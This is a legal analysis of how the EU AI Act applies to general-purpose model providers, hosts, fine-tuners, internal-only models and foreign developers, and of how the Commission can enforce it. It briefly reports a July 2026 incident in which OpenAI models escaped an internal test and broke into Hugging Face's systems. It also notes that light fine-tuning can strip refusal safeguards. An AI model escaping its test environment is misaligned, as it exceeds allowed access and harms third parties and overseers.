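| Free for academics, paid for businesses | Lost |
| Model available only on the developer's own site, for a fee or with advertisements | Lost |
| Users must hand over personal data for purposes beyond security | Lost |

A licence clause that excludes one region fails these conditions even if the developer charges nothing. Access must be open to "anyone interested", and a licence that withholds any of the four rights does not count as free and open-source. The allowance for safety terms does not cover such a clause, because it concerns dangerous applications and forbids unfair targeting of particular users. A developer that excludes a country to comply with sanctions law might argue that the exclusion is not unfair, but the guidelines do not address this point.

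A developer can therefore exclude the EU or claim the open-licence exemption, but not both. If the exclusion works, the model is not on the Union market and the developer needs no exemption. If it fails, the developer is a provider and must meet the full set of duties, including appointing a representative. Meta gets neither benefit from its Llama 4 licence, because the clause on European companies breaks the open-licence conditions without keeping the model off the Union market. The licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence, which would disqualify it from the exemption anyway.

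### Companies that host someone else's weights

Most businesses that use open weights do not run the model themselves. Suppose a company in Frankfurt downloads the Canadian developer's weights, runs them unchanged on its own servers and sells API access across the EU. Its customers would see little difference between this service and the developer's old API.

On the Commission's reading, the Canadian developer is the model's provider because its upload placed the model on the market. The Frankfurt company makes the model available again, but a model can be placed on the market only once. The Act recognizes distributors and importers of AI systems but not of general-purpose models, so the company has no duties under the chapter on general-purpose models as long as it sells only access to the unchanged model. Selling the model under a new name does not change this, because a model's provider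 must have developed it or had it developed.

A developer does not lose its exemption when a host charges fees. The Commission's payment conditions concern what the developer demands, and an open licence must let others redistribute the model, even on proprietary terms. A developer that reserved paid hosting for itself would probably lose the exemption, because it would be restricting use.

A host that adds instructions, search and a chat window and sells the result as an assistant becomes the provider of an AI system, while the developer remains the provider of the model. But if the developer validly excluded the EU, the Commission's exclusion rule would also make the host the provider of the model. A host that sold only access to the model would probably fall outside that rule, for the same reason as a routing service.

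The legal answer is the same if the weights come from a Chinese laboratory with no office, staff or customers in the EU, because Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers wherever they are established. This case is common. Chinese open-weight models account for most usage among the top models on the routing service OpenRouter, according to an estimate in Lawfare. If the laboratory's licence qualifies and its model poses no systemic risk, it needs no EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, but the Commission has nobody in the EU to ask for them.

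The definition of a provider does not cover the Frankfurt company, though a regulator will be tempted to treat it as one because it is within reach, profits from the model and could stop serving it immediately. The company also could not describe training it had no part in. A lighter duty would make more sense, requiring commercial hosts to check that a developer has published its training summary before they offer the model. The check would take minutes because the summary is public. However, hosts might drop models from small developers that have not written a summary, including some that would be legal without one because they were not released commercially.

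If the model were above the systemic-risk threshold, the laboratory would also have to report serious incidents. It may never hear of them, because it has no contract with the Frankfurt company and sees none of its traffic. The model chapter does not require the host to tell the laboratory about them.

The Commission may also designate an open model as posing systemic risk after its release, on grounds other than training compute, and the duties then start when the provider learns of the decision. The laboratory would have to appoint a representative and begin reducing the risks of a model that companies across Europe were already running, even though it could not change their copies.

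## When a fine-tune makes someone else the provider

A company that holds a model's weights can change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. For example, the Singapore company might train the Canadian developer's model on a million past job applications and their outcomes so that its hiring tool ranks candidates better. Under the AI Act, a company that alters the weights may become the model's provider, but a host that serves them unchanged does not.

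The Act does not specify when fine-tuning a model makes someone a provider. Recital 97 says that companies may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", and recital 109 limits the duties of whoever does so, but neither says how large the change must be. In its draft guidelines of April 2025, the Commission called this a "difficult question with potentially large economic implications", as quoted by PYMNTS.

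### The one-third criterion

Under the European Commission's final guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission expects that a fine-tune large enough to make the modifier a provider will change the model's behavior in ways that authorities and companies building on the model need to know about. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission thinks its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a fine-tune would change that risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, although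 the guidelines do not state this duty.

The threshold is relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model. For many language models, the guidelines approximate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (word fragments). A model with a trillion parameters and ten trillion training tokens took about 6 × 10^25 operations to train. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so using a third of the original compute means training on about a third as many tokens, which is more than three trillion in this example.

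The Singapore company's million applications, at a thousand tokens each, come to one billion tokens. Training on them once takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, less than one three-thousandth of the threshold. The April 2025 draft would have counted the company as a provider. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general-purpose AI guidelines* gives the draft's threshold as a fixed 3 × 10^21 operations, approximately. By making the threshold relative, the Commission spared almost every business that adapts a large model for its own use.

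### When the original figure is unknown

Many developers of closed models do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

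Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and the modifier used 5 × 10^24. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, the modifier's threshold is a third of the original figure, or 2 × 10^25, so it is not a provider. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^24, and the same training would make it the provider of a model with systemic risk.

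The modifier can avoid becoming the provider without knowing exactly how much compute trained the original model. It used 5 × 10^24 operations, so it needs only a sound estimate that the original took more than 1.5 × 10^25, which is over three times as much. The guidelines accept estimates with an error margin of 30%. Knowing only that the Act presumes the model to pose systemic risk is not enough, because that presumption starts at 10^25.

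Not knowing how much compute was used to train the original model can be a greater disadvantage for models without systemic risk. Training the original may have taken anything from about 10^23 to 10^25 operations, so the true threshold can be up to a hundred times higher than the substitute threshold.

A closed developer can therefore affect its customers' legal position by what it discloses. If it gives a customer the compute figure, even in confidence, the customer may have no duties as a model provider. If it refuses, the customer has to assume the lowest figure that the presumption allows. Customers planning heavy modifications should ask for the figure before signing a contract.

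The substitute should matter less for open weights, since anyone who downloads them can count the parameters and then needs only the amount of training data to estimate the training compute. It matters most for a company that runs a closed model on its own machines under licence, or that modifies an open model whose developer disclosed little about its training.

### Fine-tuning through an API

Most customers who fine-tune a closed model never receive its weights. The customer chooses examples of requests and good answers and uploads them. The developer trains an adapted version on its own servers and keeps it there, and the customer calls that version through the API.

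In a footnote, the European Commission leaves open whether the customer or the original provider has modified a model when, for example, the customer fine-tunes it through an API. It wants a case-by-case assessment in which control over the weights may be an important factor.

The Commission does not explain the choice, but there are practical reasons for it. The customer often cannot calculate either side of the one-third comparison, because it sees a bill rather than the number of parameters or chips, while the developer can calculate both. The developer can also test the adapted version, filter its answers and switch it off, as a regulator would want a responsible company to do.

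If the developer counts as the modifier, there is no new provider, however much training the customer orders, because a developer's changes to its own model do not create a new model. Orrick notes that the final guidelines made this explicit by applying the one-third threshold only to downstream companies. The developer's continuing duties, such as keeping its documentation up to date, would then cover the versions it trains for customers.

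This result complicates the training summary and the copyright policy, because the customer supplied the examples and the contract may bar the developer from looking at them.

The provider is harder to identify when a customer orders a very large custom version and sells it in the EU under its own name, but it should be the customer. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that *has a model developed* and places it on the market under its own name. Control of the weights favors treating the developer as the provider, but the definition is binding and the footnote makes control only one factor. The Singapore company, with its billion tokens, is not a model provider under either test.

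### A fine-tune made abroad

Whether the Act applies to a fine-tuned model depends on whether the model reaches the Union market and whether the law treats it as a different model from the original. Where the company does the fine-tuning does not matter, because Article 2(1)(a) covers providers wherever they are.

Suppose the Canadian developer published the weights of a model trained with 10^24 operations in March 2025. In 2026 the Singapore company downloads them, fine-tunes the model on its own machines with 4 × 10^23 operations, and opens an API to customers in Lyon. The fine-tuning used more than a third of the original compute, so the company is presumably the provider of the modified model. Opening the API places that model on the Union market. The Canadian developer remains the provider of the original.

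The compliance deadline depends on whether the modified model counts as a separate placement on the market. The Canadian developer has until 2 August 2027 to comply because its model reached the market before August 2025. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) observes that the Commission seems to avoid expressly calling the modified model a new model, but concludes that the rules should still apply to someone who significantly changes an older model after 2 August 2025. That is the better view, because Recital 97 refers to new models and because a company could otherwise transform any model from early 2025 and claim the original developer's extra time.

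If the Singapore company had used only 10^23 operations, its fine-tune would normally create no new placement. The Canadian developer's upload would remain the only one, and the Singapore company would have duties only for any system it built. Customers in Lyon would be using a model altered in Singapore, and the model rules would not require any company to document the alteration. The Commission accepts this for minor changes, and its page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* presents it as a pragmatic choice.

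The documentation rules leave a gap if the original model never reached the Union market. Under Recital 109, the modifier complements the existing documentation, but a developer that validly excluded the EU has no duty under the Act to write any. The Singapore company would have to describe only its own training under the modification rule, but might have to answer for the whole model under the exclusion rule. The guidelines do not resolve this conflict. The company can at least describe its own modification, though that leaves most of the model undocumented.

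### What the modifier has to do

The duties of a modifier that becomes a provider are mostly narrow:

- Its technical documentation, and the information it gives to companies building on the model, need cover only the modification.
- Its copyright policy and training summary need cover only the data it used for the modification.
- If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint an authorised representative there.

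A modifier that publishes its version under a qualifying open licence can also use the open-source exemption, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The burden is much heavier if the original model posed systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified version also poses systemic risk, and does not limit the extra duties to the modification. One of those duties is to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the modifier has crossed the threshold or will cross it, which can happen before training ends.

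The company in the worked example could face these duties because it did not know one number. A modifier can argue that its version poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties continue while the Commission decides.

### Whether compute measures the right thing

Compute shows how much training a modifier did, but it may be a poor measure of how much the model changed. Developments in 2025 and 2026 have made this objection more serious.

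Developers have used distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, to give small models much of a larger model's reasoning skill with fairly little extra training. The Commission's method of counting compute leaves out the compute that trained the stronger model, even though the skill came from that training. But if the modified model poses systemic risk, the modifier must count the compute used to generate the answers, unless the answers are publicly accessible.

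Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt tasks and rewards the successful attempts. It has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, sometimes with a small fraction of the original run's compute. The guidelines exclude the compute for training a reward model, which scores the attempts. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", so a modifier might argue that the compute for generating the attempts does not count either.

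Removing safeguards takes even less compute. Researchers have repeatedly shown that fine-tuning on a small set of examples can stop an open-weight model from refusing dangerous requests, and some methods edit the weights directly with almost no training. Such a change can affect systemic risk more than training on a trillion tokens of ordinary text.

The thresholds also fit together badly. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and a company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24. The guidelines include the compute used to train the original weights, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold for presuming systemic risk. But the company added only 22% of the original compute, too little to make it a provider under the one-third criterion, and the original developer never crossed 10^25, so possibly nobody has to notify the Commission.

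*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute tracks a model's capabilities and risks. That is a reasonable basis for sorting models by the size of their original training run, but a weaker one for judging later modifications. The research institute FIZ Karlsruhe, in its *GPAI Consultation* response, rejected compute as the best measure even for deciding which models are general-purpose.

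The European Commission replies that the criterion is "primarily forward-looking". It concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion now, expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute, and says it may change its approach as technology and the market develop. The reply has some merit, because reinforcement learning can use a great deal of compute and a company that used it on a large scale could cross the one-third threshold. But the reply only addresses the complaint that the threshold is too high. More effective methods that need less compute would make the threshold a worse measure over time, however much compute other modifiers use.

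A better defence of the one-third compute threshold is that it is only indicative. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that other factors can make a change significant, and systemic risk is part of the test. The Commission could therefore treat a business as a provider if it strips the safeguards from a powerful model and sells the result, even if it used hardly any compute. Some coverage obscures this, including The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, which reported that modifiers come under the rules only above one third. CMS gives the safer advice that companies should record why their changes are not significant.

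### Changing a system instead of a model

The Act has a different rule for AI systems, with no compute threshold. Under Article 25(1), a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, makes a "substantial modification" to one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change made after the system reaches the market or enters service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. The test for a system therefore depends on what the provider assessed, whereas the test for a model depends on how much compute the developer used to train it.

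*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, June 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses the tool to judge staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds analysis of video recordings. Schnurr thinks this probably amounts to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the series it belongs to.

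He finds other changes harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the latest year's applications, or lower the cut-off score in the vendor's own settings. The vendor might also replace the underlying general-purpose model. The classification depends largely on how broadly the vendor wrote its original assessment. Changes that the vendor planned and documented for a system that keeps learning do not count.

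Unlike the model rule, the rule for high-risk systems can apply to a company that trains nothing. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company calls a general-purpose assistant through an API and uses a carefully written prompt to get a ranked list of applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the assistant's purpose. Under the model rule, a company could use 5 × 10^24 operations to fine-tune a frontier model and have no duties as a model provider.

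As with a model, it does not matter where a hosted tool is changed. If the Singapore company alters the hiring tool on its own servers, the recruiters in Lyon use the altered version the next time they log in. After a substantial modification, the company would need a new conformity assessment, though the Blue Guide does not require it to repeat tests on parts the change did not affect.

Modifying a system can even determine whether the high-risk rules apply. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system like the hiring tool that is in service before 2 December 2027 comes under those rules only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. A tool that its supplier updates every month will probably come under them before long, unless authorities count only large changes as significant.

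When another company takes over as provider, the original provider must give it the information and technical access it needs. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exemption resembles the Commission's rule on excluding the EU market and has similar weaknesses. Schnurr notes that an API supplier may be unable to see how its customers use the system, and that the Act does not appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about the change.

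Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, cover only which systems are high-risk. According to Schnurr's *Rules for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act*, the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, was still drafting the other guidelines in June. Schnurr suggests that the office also publish voluntary model contract terms.

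His paper on modification recommends listing which changes count and which do not, with changes to safeguards as a separate category. He also proposes checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. The rule for models needs a similar check. If one company fine-tunes a model using 30% of the original compute and another company fine-tunes the result using another 30%, neither exceeds the one-third threshold, and the guidelines do not provide for adding the two together.

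## Models used only by their developer, and training done abroad

Developers often use a new model themselves for months before selling it, and they never release some models. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. In May 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

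In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) asks whether the AI Act applies to a model its developer has used only in-house. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use, but the AI Act has no equally clear rule.

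### How internal use could fall under the Act

Pistillo begins with AI systems because companies rarely use a model on its own. A coding agent, for example, also needs access to files, tools and computing power. Suppose the Canadian developer gives staff in its Paris office a coding agent that nobody outside the company can use.

The most natural argument is that the developer has put the agent into service. Article 3(11) defines this to include supply "for own use in the Union", and Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers wherever they are based.

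The developer may also be a deployer located in the EU under Article 2(1)(b). Pistillo suggests that EU-based staff could be deployers, but the company is the better candidate because a deployer uses a system under its own authority, and employees work under their employer's. If the agent runs only in Toronto and the developer sends its research results to staff in Paris, those staff use the agent's output in the Union, so Article 2(1)(c) applies.

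Pistillo's argument from "commercial activity", a condition for placing a system on the market, is weaker. He relies on the Blue Guide's broad reading of the term and on the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation, whose definition of it covers goods "for use in the business of the operator or trader itself". On that basis, giving the agent to the Paris staff would place it on the market. Pistillo concedes that this stretches the ordinary meaning and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The deforestation regulation also supports the opposite conclusion, since its drafters included a company's own use in the definition and the AI Act's drafters did not.

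The Blue Guide is inconsistent about goods that manufacturers make for their own use. It lists them among goods not placed on the market, but adds that some EU laws cover them anyway. Since putting into service includes own use, the guide on balance supports treating the Paris agent as put into service but not placed on the market.

A general-purpose model falls under the EU AI Act only when its provider places it on the market. Pistillo relies on recital 97, which treats a model that a provider builds into its own system as placed on the market once that system enters service. If a few of a developer's staff in Paris used its internal agent, the Act could therefore cover the model inside the agent, even if the developer had never sold that model.

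A court might resist that result. For API access, recital 97 only helps explain the undefined word "supply". Here, it would treat a developer's own use of a model as placing it on the market, even though nobody outside the company receives anything. The developer could argue that this changes the definition, which a recital cannot do under *Nilsson*.

### Internal processes that serve outsiders

Under Recital 97, the duties on models also should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.

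The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give internal use that fails either condition as an example of placing the model on the market. The recital does not quite support this, because exempting some internal use does not make all other internal use count. Still, the exemption would have little purpose if internal use never counted as market placement.

Unlike the guidelines' other examples, this one does not mention the Union market. Read literally, it would cover a Singapore bank that runs its own model only for customers in Singapore. Article 2(1)(a) rules that out, so the product or service must reach the Union, or the process must affect people's rights there. The example also conflicts with the Blue Guide's position on goods that a manufacturer makes for its own use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the example without adding reasons.

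### The research exemptions

Developers could argue for two exemptions. Under one of these, Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a system or model before it reaches the market or enters service. A developer could argue that everything it does with an unreleased model is development.

Pistillo replies that the exemption covers work on a model, whereas internal deployment means using it for other work. Once the Paris staff rely on the agent, it is in service and the exemption has ended. Under Recital 25, the Act applies when a system enters service as a result of the research, which supports his reading. He leaves open whether the exemption covers every stage before that, including planning, pre-training and later training.

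Testing and use overlap in practice, because staff often test a model by giving it real work. The July incident began in an evaluation, which is testing in the ordinary sense. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial that a company runs outside the laboratory to gather data. A model that escapes from a simulated environment does not fit that definition well.

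OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act made the incident reportable but may not cover future incidents.

The other exemption, Article 2(6), applies to systems and models that a developer has "specifically developed" and deploys for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A developer might claim it for a model that only does AI research. Pistillo reads it narrowly because of the words "specifically" and "sole". A model that also drafts the company's contracts does not qualify. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which the Act covers once the resulting system is in service.

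The Act does not define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research can extend to a pilot plant or full-scale production. Pistillo applies the same considerations of scale and purpose to AI. Training a small model with a deliberate fault to study that fault would be scientific research. Improving a training pipeline or using chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

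Scale is a doubtful test of whether AI work counts as research. Pistillo himself points out that the Large Hadron Collider is large but not product-oriented, and that a GDPR recital counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. Purpose is the better test, although research into how models learn may later shape a product.

The wording "AI systems *or* AI models" could also create a gap. A developer might build a special research system around a general-purpose model and claim the exemption for the system alone. If recital 97 was the only reason the Act covered the model, exempting the system might exempt the model too.

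Pistillo reconciles the provisions by giving each its own role. Article 2(8) covers the work before anyone uses the model, Article 2(1) applies from internal or external deployment onwards, and Article 2(6) excludes tools built only for science. This reading is coherent but depends on internal use counting as "putting into service". Otherwise, a developer that never releases a model could stay under Article 2(8) indefinitely.

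### An unreleased model that builds the released one

Suppose the Canadian developer closes its Paris office and does all its work in Toronto. It uses Model A only internally, to write code and produce training examples for Model B. It then sells API access to Model B to a software company in Lyon. The developer is clearly the provider of Model B, but it is less clear whether the Act covers Model A.

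The developer's own use of Model A does not bring it under the Act, because all of that use takes place in Canada. The output test is also a weak basis for applying the Act, because the code Model A produced runs on servers in Virginia and the French customers receive Model B's answers. If Model A's output were "used" in France whenever Model B answered a question there, the Act would cover any AI system that had helped to design a product sold in the EU.

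The case for jurisdiction is stronger if Model A wrote software that the Lyon company installs on its own machines. But Article 2(1)(c) covers only systems, so it would not trigger the duties to test the model and reduce its systemic risks. Few duties apply to a coding agent that is not high-risk.

That leaves the Commission's example, which depends on whether the internal process is essential to *providing* the service.

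| What Model A does | Essential to providing Model B's service? |
|---|---|
| Checks each of Model B's answers before the customer receives it | Yes |
| Maintains the software that serves Model B | Arguably, if engineers could not keep the service running without it |
| Produced Model B's training examples last year | Only if providing a service includes developing it |
| Drafts the developer's contracts | No |

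The narrower reading fits the word "providing" better, since the developer can keep selling Model B after switching Model A off. But it leaves out the use that worries many researchers most, and recital 110 mentions models training other models as a source of systemic risk. The Commission therefore has a reason to prefer the broader reading, and that reason will get stronger as developers use models for more of their engineering.

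The answer changes if both models come from the same large pre-training run, because the Commission then treats them as one model, whether or not the developer has released each version. Selling Model B would then bring Model A under the Act too, so a developer that sells a restricted version and keeps a stronger one for itself would have duties covering both. If Model A had its own pre-training run, it would be a separate model, and selling Model B would not bring it under the Act.

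The Commission might also learn about Model A through Model B. It accepts a voluntary code of practice as a way for developers to show that they comply. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must report how they intend to develop a model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models.

### Duties that begin before release

The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks across the model's whole lifecycle, starting with the large pre-training run. The two weeks for notifying the Commission can begin before that run, because developers reserve computing power in advance and the Commission expects them to estimate the total they will use before they start. Under the code of practice, signatories continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

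These duties seem to conflict with Article 2(8), which exempts development before release. They also bind a "provider", and a developer becomes one only by placing the model on the market. The duties make most sense as conditions for a release the developer already plans. The developer has to do the work during training because it cannot do it later. The Commission's FAQ supports this reading, since in it the Commission asks providers to notify the AI Office of models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that will never supply or use its model in the EU would not have to notify the AI Office.

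Pistillo is right to separate these early duties from the question of internal use, because they determine what a developer must do for a model the Act covers, not whether the Act covers it.

The difficult case is a developer that trains a model for Canadian customers, then decides a year later to open the API to the EU. It can test the finished model and document what it knows, but it cannot redo decisions it made during training. The Commission's guidelines do not explain how to treat this limitation. A developer that might enter the EU later should keep records from the start of training.

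### Training in another country

The same question arises with copyright, because most of the copying happens before release and often outside the EU. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a copyright policy that respects rightsholders' opt-outs under the 2019 Copyright Directive. The directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has opted out. For online content, the opt-out should be machine-readable.

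Under recital 106, providers must follow this policy wherever the copying for training took place. The recital's stated aim is to stop a provider from gaining an advantage on the EU market by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

The main objection is that copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where someone copies a work governs the copying. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, gives an example from law professor Alexander Peukert. A company trains a model in Japan and offers it in the EU, and a European rightsholder complains that the company ignored its opt-out. Even if a European court heard the case, it would apply Japanese law to the training, and Japan's data-mining rules are more permissive. Offering the model in the EU is a separate act that does not breach the data-mining rules.

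Quintais also reads Article 53(1)(c) as requiring compliance only with EU copyright law, which does not govern copying in Japan. He argues that recital 106 adds a rule that the article does not contain, which a recital cannot do. He concludes that a provider need not respect EU opt-outs for training outside the Union. He wrote the brief for a Lisbon Council research project that Meta and Google supported, although he states that he worked independently.

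As a compromise, some scholars have suggested applying the duty only if the developer collected material from servers in the EU. Quintais doubts this would work, because content delivery networks keep copies of a website on servers in many countries. In *Wintersteiger* (2012), the Court of Justice declined to base jurisdiction on a server whose location was uncertain.

### Copyright policy as a condition of sale

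Defenders of recital 106 reply that it sets a condition for entering the EU market and does not regulate copying in Japan. The company may train there as Japanese law allows, but to sell the model in the EU, it must have respected EU opt-outs. The deforestation regulation similarly makes access to the EU market for commodities such as cocoa depend on what happened to the land where farmers grew them.

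The reply is stronger than Quintais allows, because the wording of Article 53(1)(c) supports it. The article requires a policy to identify and comply with reservations "expressed pursuant to Article 4(3)" of the directive. If a French photo agency puts a machine-readable opt-out on its website, it has expressed such a reservation, wherever a developer later copies the pictures. Recital 106 therefore adopts one of two possible readings of the article, as recital 97 does for API access. On Quintais's reading, the duty to respect opt-outs would require very little of a developer that trains entirely outside the EU.

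He is right that a company that ignores the opt-out in Japan may face administrative penalties under the AI Act, but that this does not make the copying an infringement of EU copyright. The photo agency therefore cannot sue for it under the Act. He also rightly rejects the argument that training and sale form a single process to which EU copyright law should apply. Copyright law treats copying works and offering a model as separate acts.

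A breach is also hard to prove. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, notes that rightsholders cannot inspect the training data, so the provider's public summary is their only routine source of information. The duty to publish this summary raises fewer territorial problems, since it requires the provider to describe the training content but does not require it to follow any particular copyright rule when copying that content.

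The European Parliament wants to go further than recital 106. On 10 March 2026 it adopted a resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to its *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. SCL's *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI* (2026) reports that members want EU copyright law to apply to all generative AI on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. Jacobacci's *European Parliament adopts resolution on copyright and generative AI* says the aim is to stop developers from avoiding EU rules by training elsewhere. It would then be unlawful to offer a model that did not comply on the EU market.

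Recital 106 calls only for a copyright policy, whereas Parliament's approach would apply the copyright rules themselves. Copying that was lawful in Japan could then count against the model in Europe, which makes the territorial objection much harder to answer. Parliament's resolution is not legislation, although the Commission welcomed it in its formal reply. Parliament also described the directive's application to generative AI training as ambiguous, which supports Quintais's argument that existing law does not yet go as far as Parliament would like.

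## What a regulator can do to a developer with no local presence

Suppose the Canadian developer opens its API to companies in France, has no staff or office in Europe and does not answer the European Commission's letters. The Commission interprets the AI Act as binding the developer from its first French account. Whether anyone can make the developer comply depends on what it owns in the EU and whom it relies on there.

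Under the EU treaties, national courts and bailiffs enforce the Commission's fines in every member state, so the Commission could have them seize the developer's bank account in Paris or money its French customers owe. It cannot seize the developer's assets in Toronto this way. Canadian and American courts have long refused to collect another state's penalties, and the model statute on foreign money judgments that most US states have adopted excludes fines. A French company that won damages from the developer in a French court would have a better chance of collecting in Toronto than the Commission would.

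### The authorised representative

Article 54 of the AI Act tries to close this gap in advance by requiring a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Under a written mandate, the representative checks that the provider has written the technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and responds to the AI Office. The AI Office can address the representative instead of the provider, which removes any argument about whether a letter reached the company. If the representative thinks the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

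William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* overstates what Article 54 achieves when it says these rules ensure that someone within EU jurisdiction can always be held accountable. The AI Act's fines for breaches of the model rules fall on providers, not on their representatives. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, allows authorities to hold a foreign platform's legal representative liable. The duty to appoint a representative is also no easier to enforce than the other duties, and a developer that intends to ignore the AI Act will not appoint one.

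The representative gives the AI Office someone to write to and access to a set of documents, but no assets to seize. A representative is therefore most useful when the developer is far away but willing to comply.

### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use four main powers against providers of general-purpose models.

| Article | Power | What it needs from a developer abroad |
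|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | An answer |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | Little for a public API or open weights, full cooperation for anything deeper |
| 93 | Require compliance or risk reduction, or require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Obedience |
| 101 | Fine up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Assets in the EU, or a wish to keep doing business there |

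The €15 million figure matters most for small developers. A company with €10 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €300 million, while one with €7 million in turnover faces a maximum of €15 million, more than twice what it takes in each year.

The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing to answer an inquiry, giving false or incomplete answers, or refusing to give evaluators access, each of which is a separate ground for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes how this works in practice, with a second request after an unanswered first one and a fine possible only after that.

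Evaluation requires the least cooperation from the developer. The Commission can test a public API much as a customer would, and it can download open weights and test them without asking anyone. These tests would not show how the developer trained the model or what safeguards protect its servers.

Before the Commission orders measures under Article 93, it can open a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can then make these commitments binding. This suits a developer that wants to stay in the market, but one that doesn't can decline to take part.

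### Withdrawing a model

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. Withdrawal means stopping a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Article 93 applies both words to models without adapting the definitions.

For an API, withdrawal most naturally means closing the service to new customers in the EU, and recall means closing existing accounts. Recall is as easy as withdrawal because the developer keeps the model. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down two models within hours. The order would concern the Union market, so the developer could keep serving Canada, but it would also have to stop customers such as the Singapore company from taking the model into France. A restriction could be narrower, such as an order to remove a feature that lets the model run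 code on its own.

Deleting an open-weight model's download page or refusing downloads from EU addresses would probably count as withdrawal. A recall would mean asking everyone who has a copy to delete it, and the developer could not check whether they had. Companies that host the weights in Frankfurt could stop at once, but Article 93 of the EU AI Act is addressed to providers, and a company that hosts a model without modifying it is not a provider.

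An order to withdraw works best against the developer of a hosted model, as long as the developer obeys. If the developer refuses, the Commission cannot shut the model off itself.

### The first requests

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler takes the requests to show that the office now expects foreign providers to have a representative. His firm sells that service, but the expectation follows from the Act.

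The Commission required more than thirty companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv reports that the Commission chose developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about protecting their models from theft, giving outside evaluators access and monitoring use after release.

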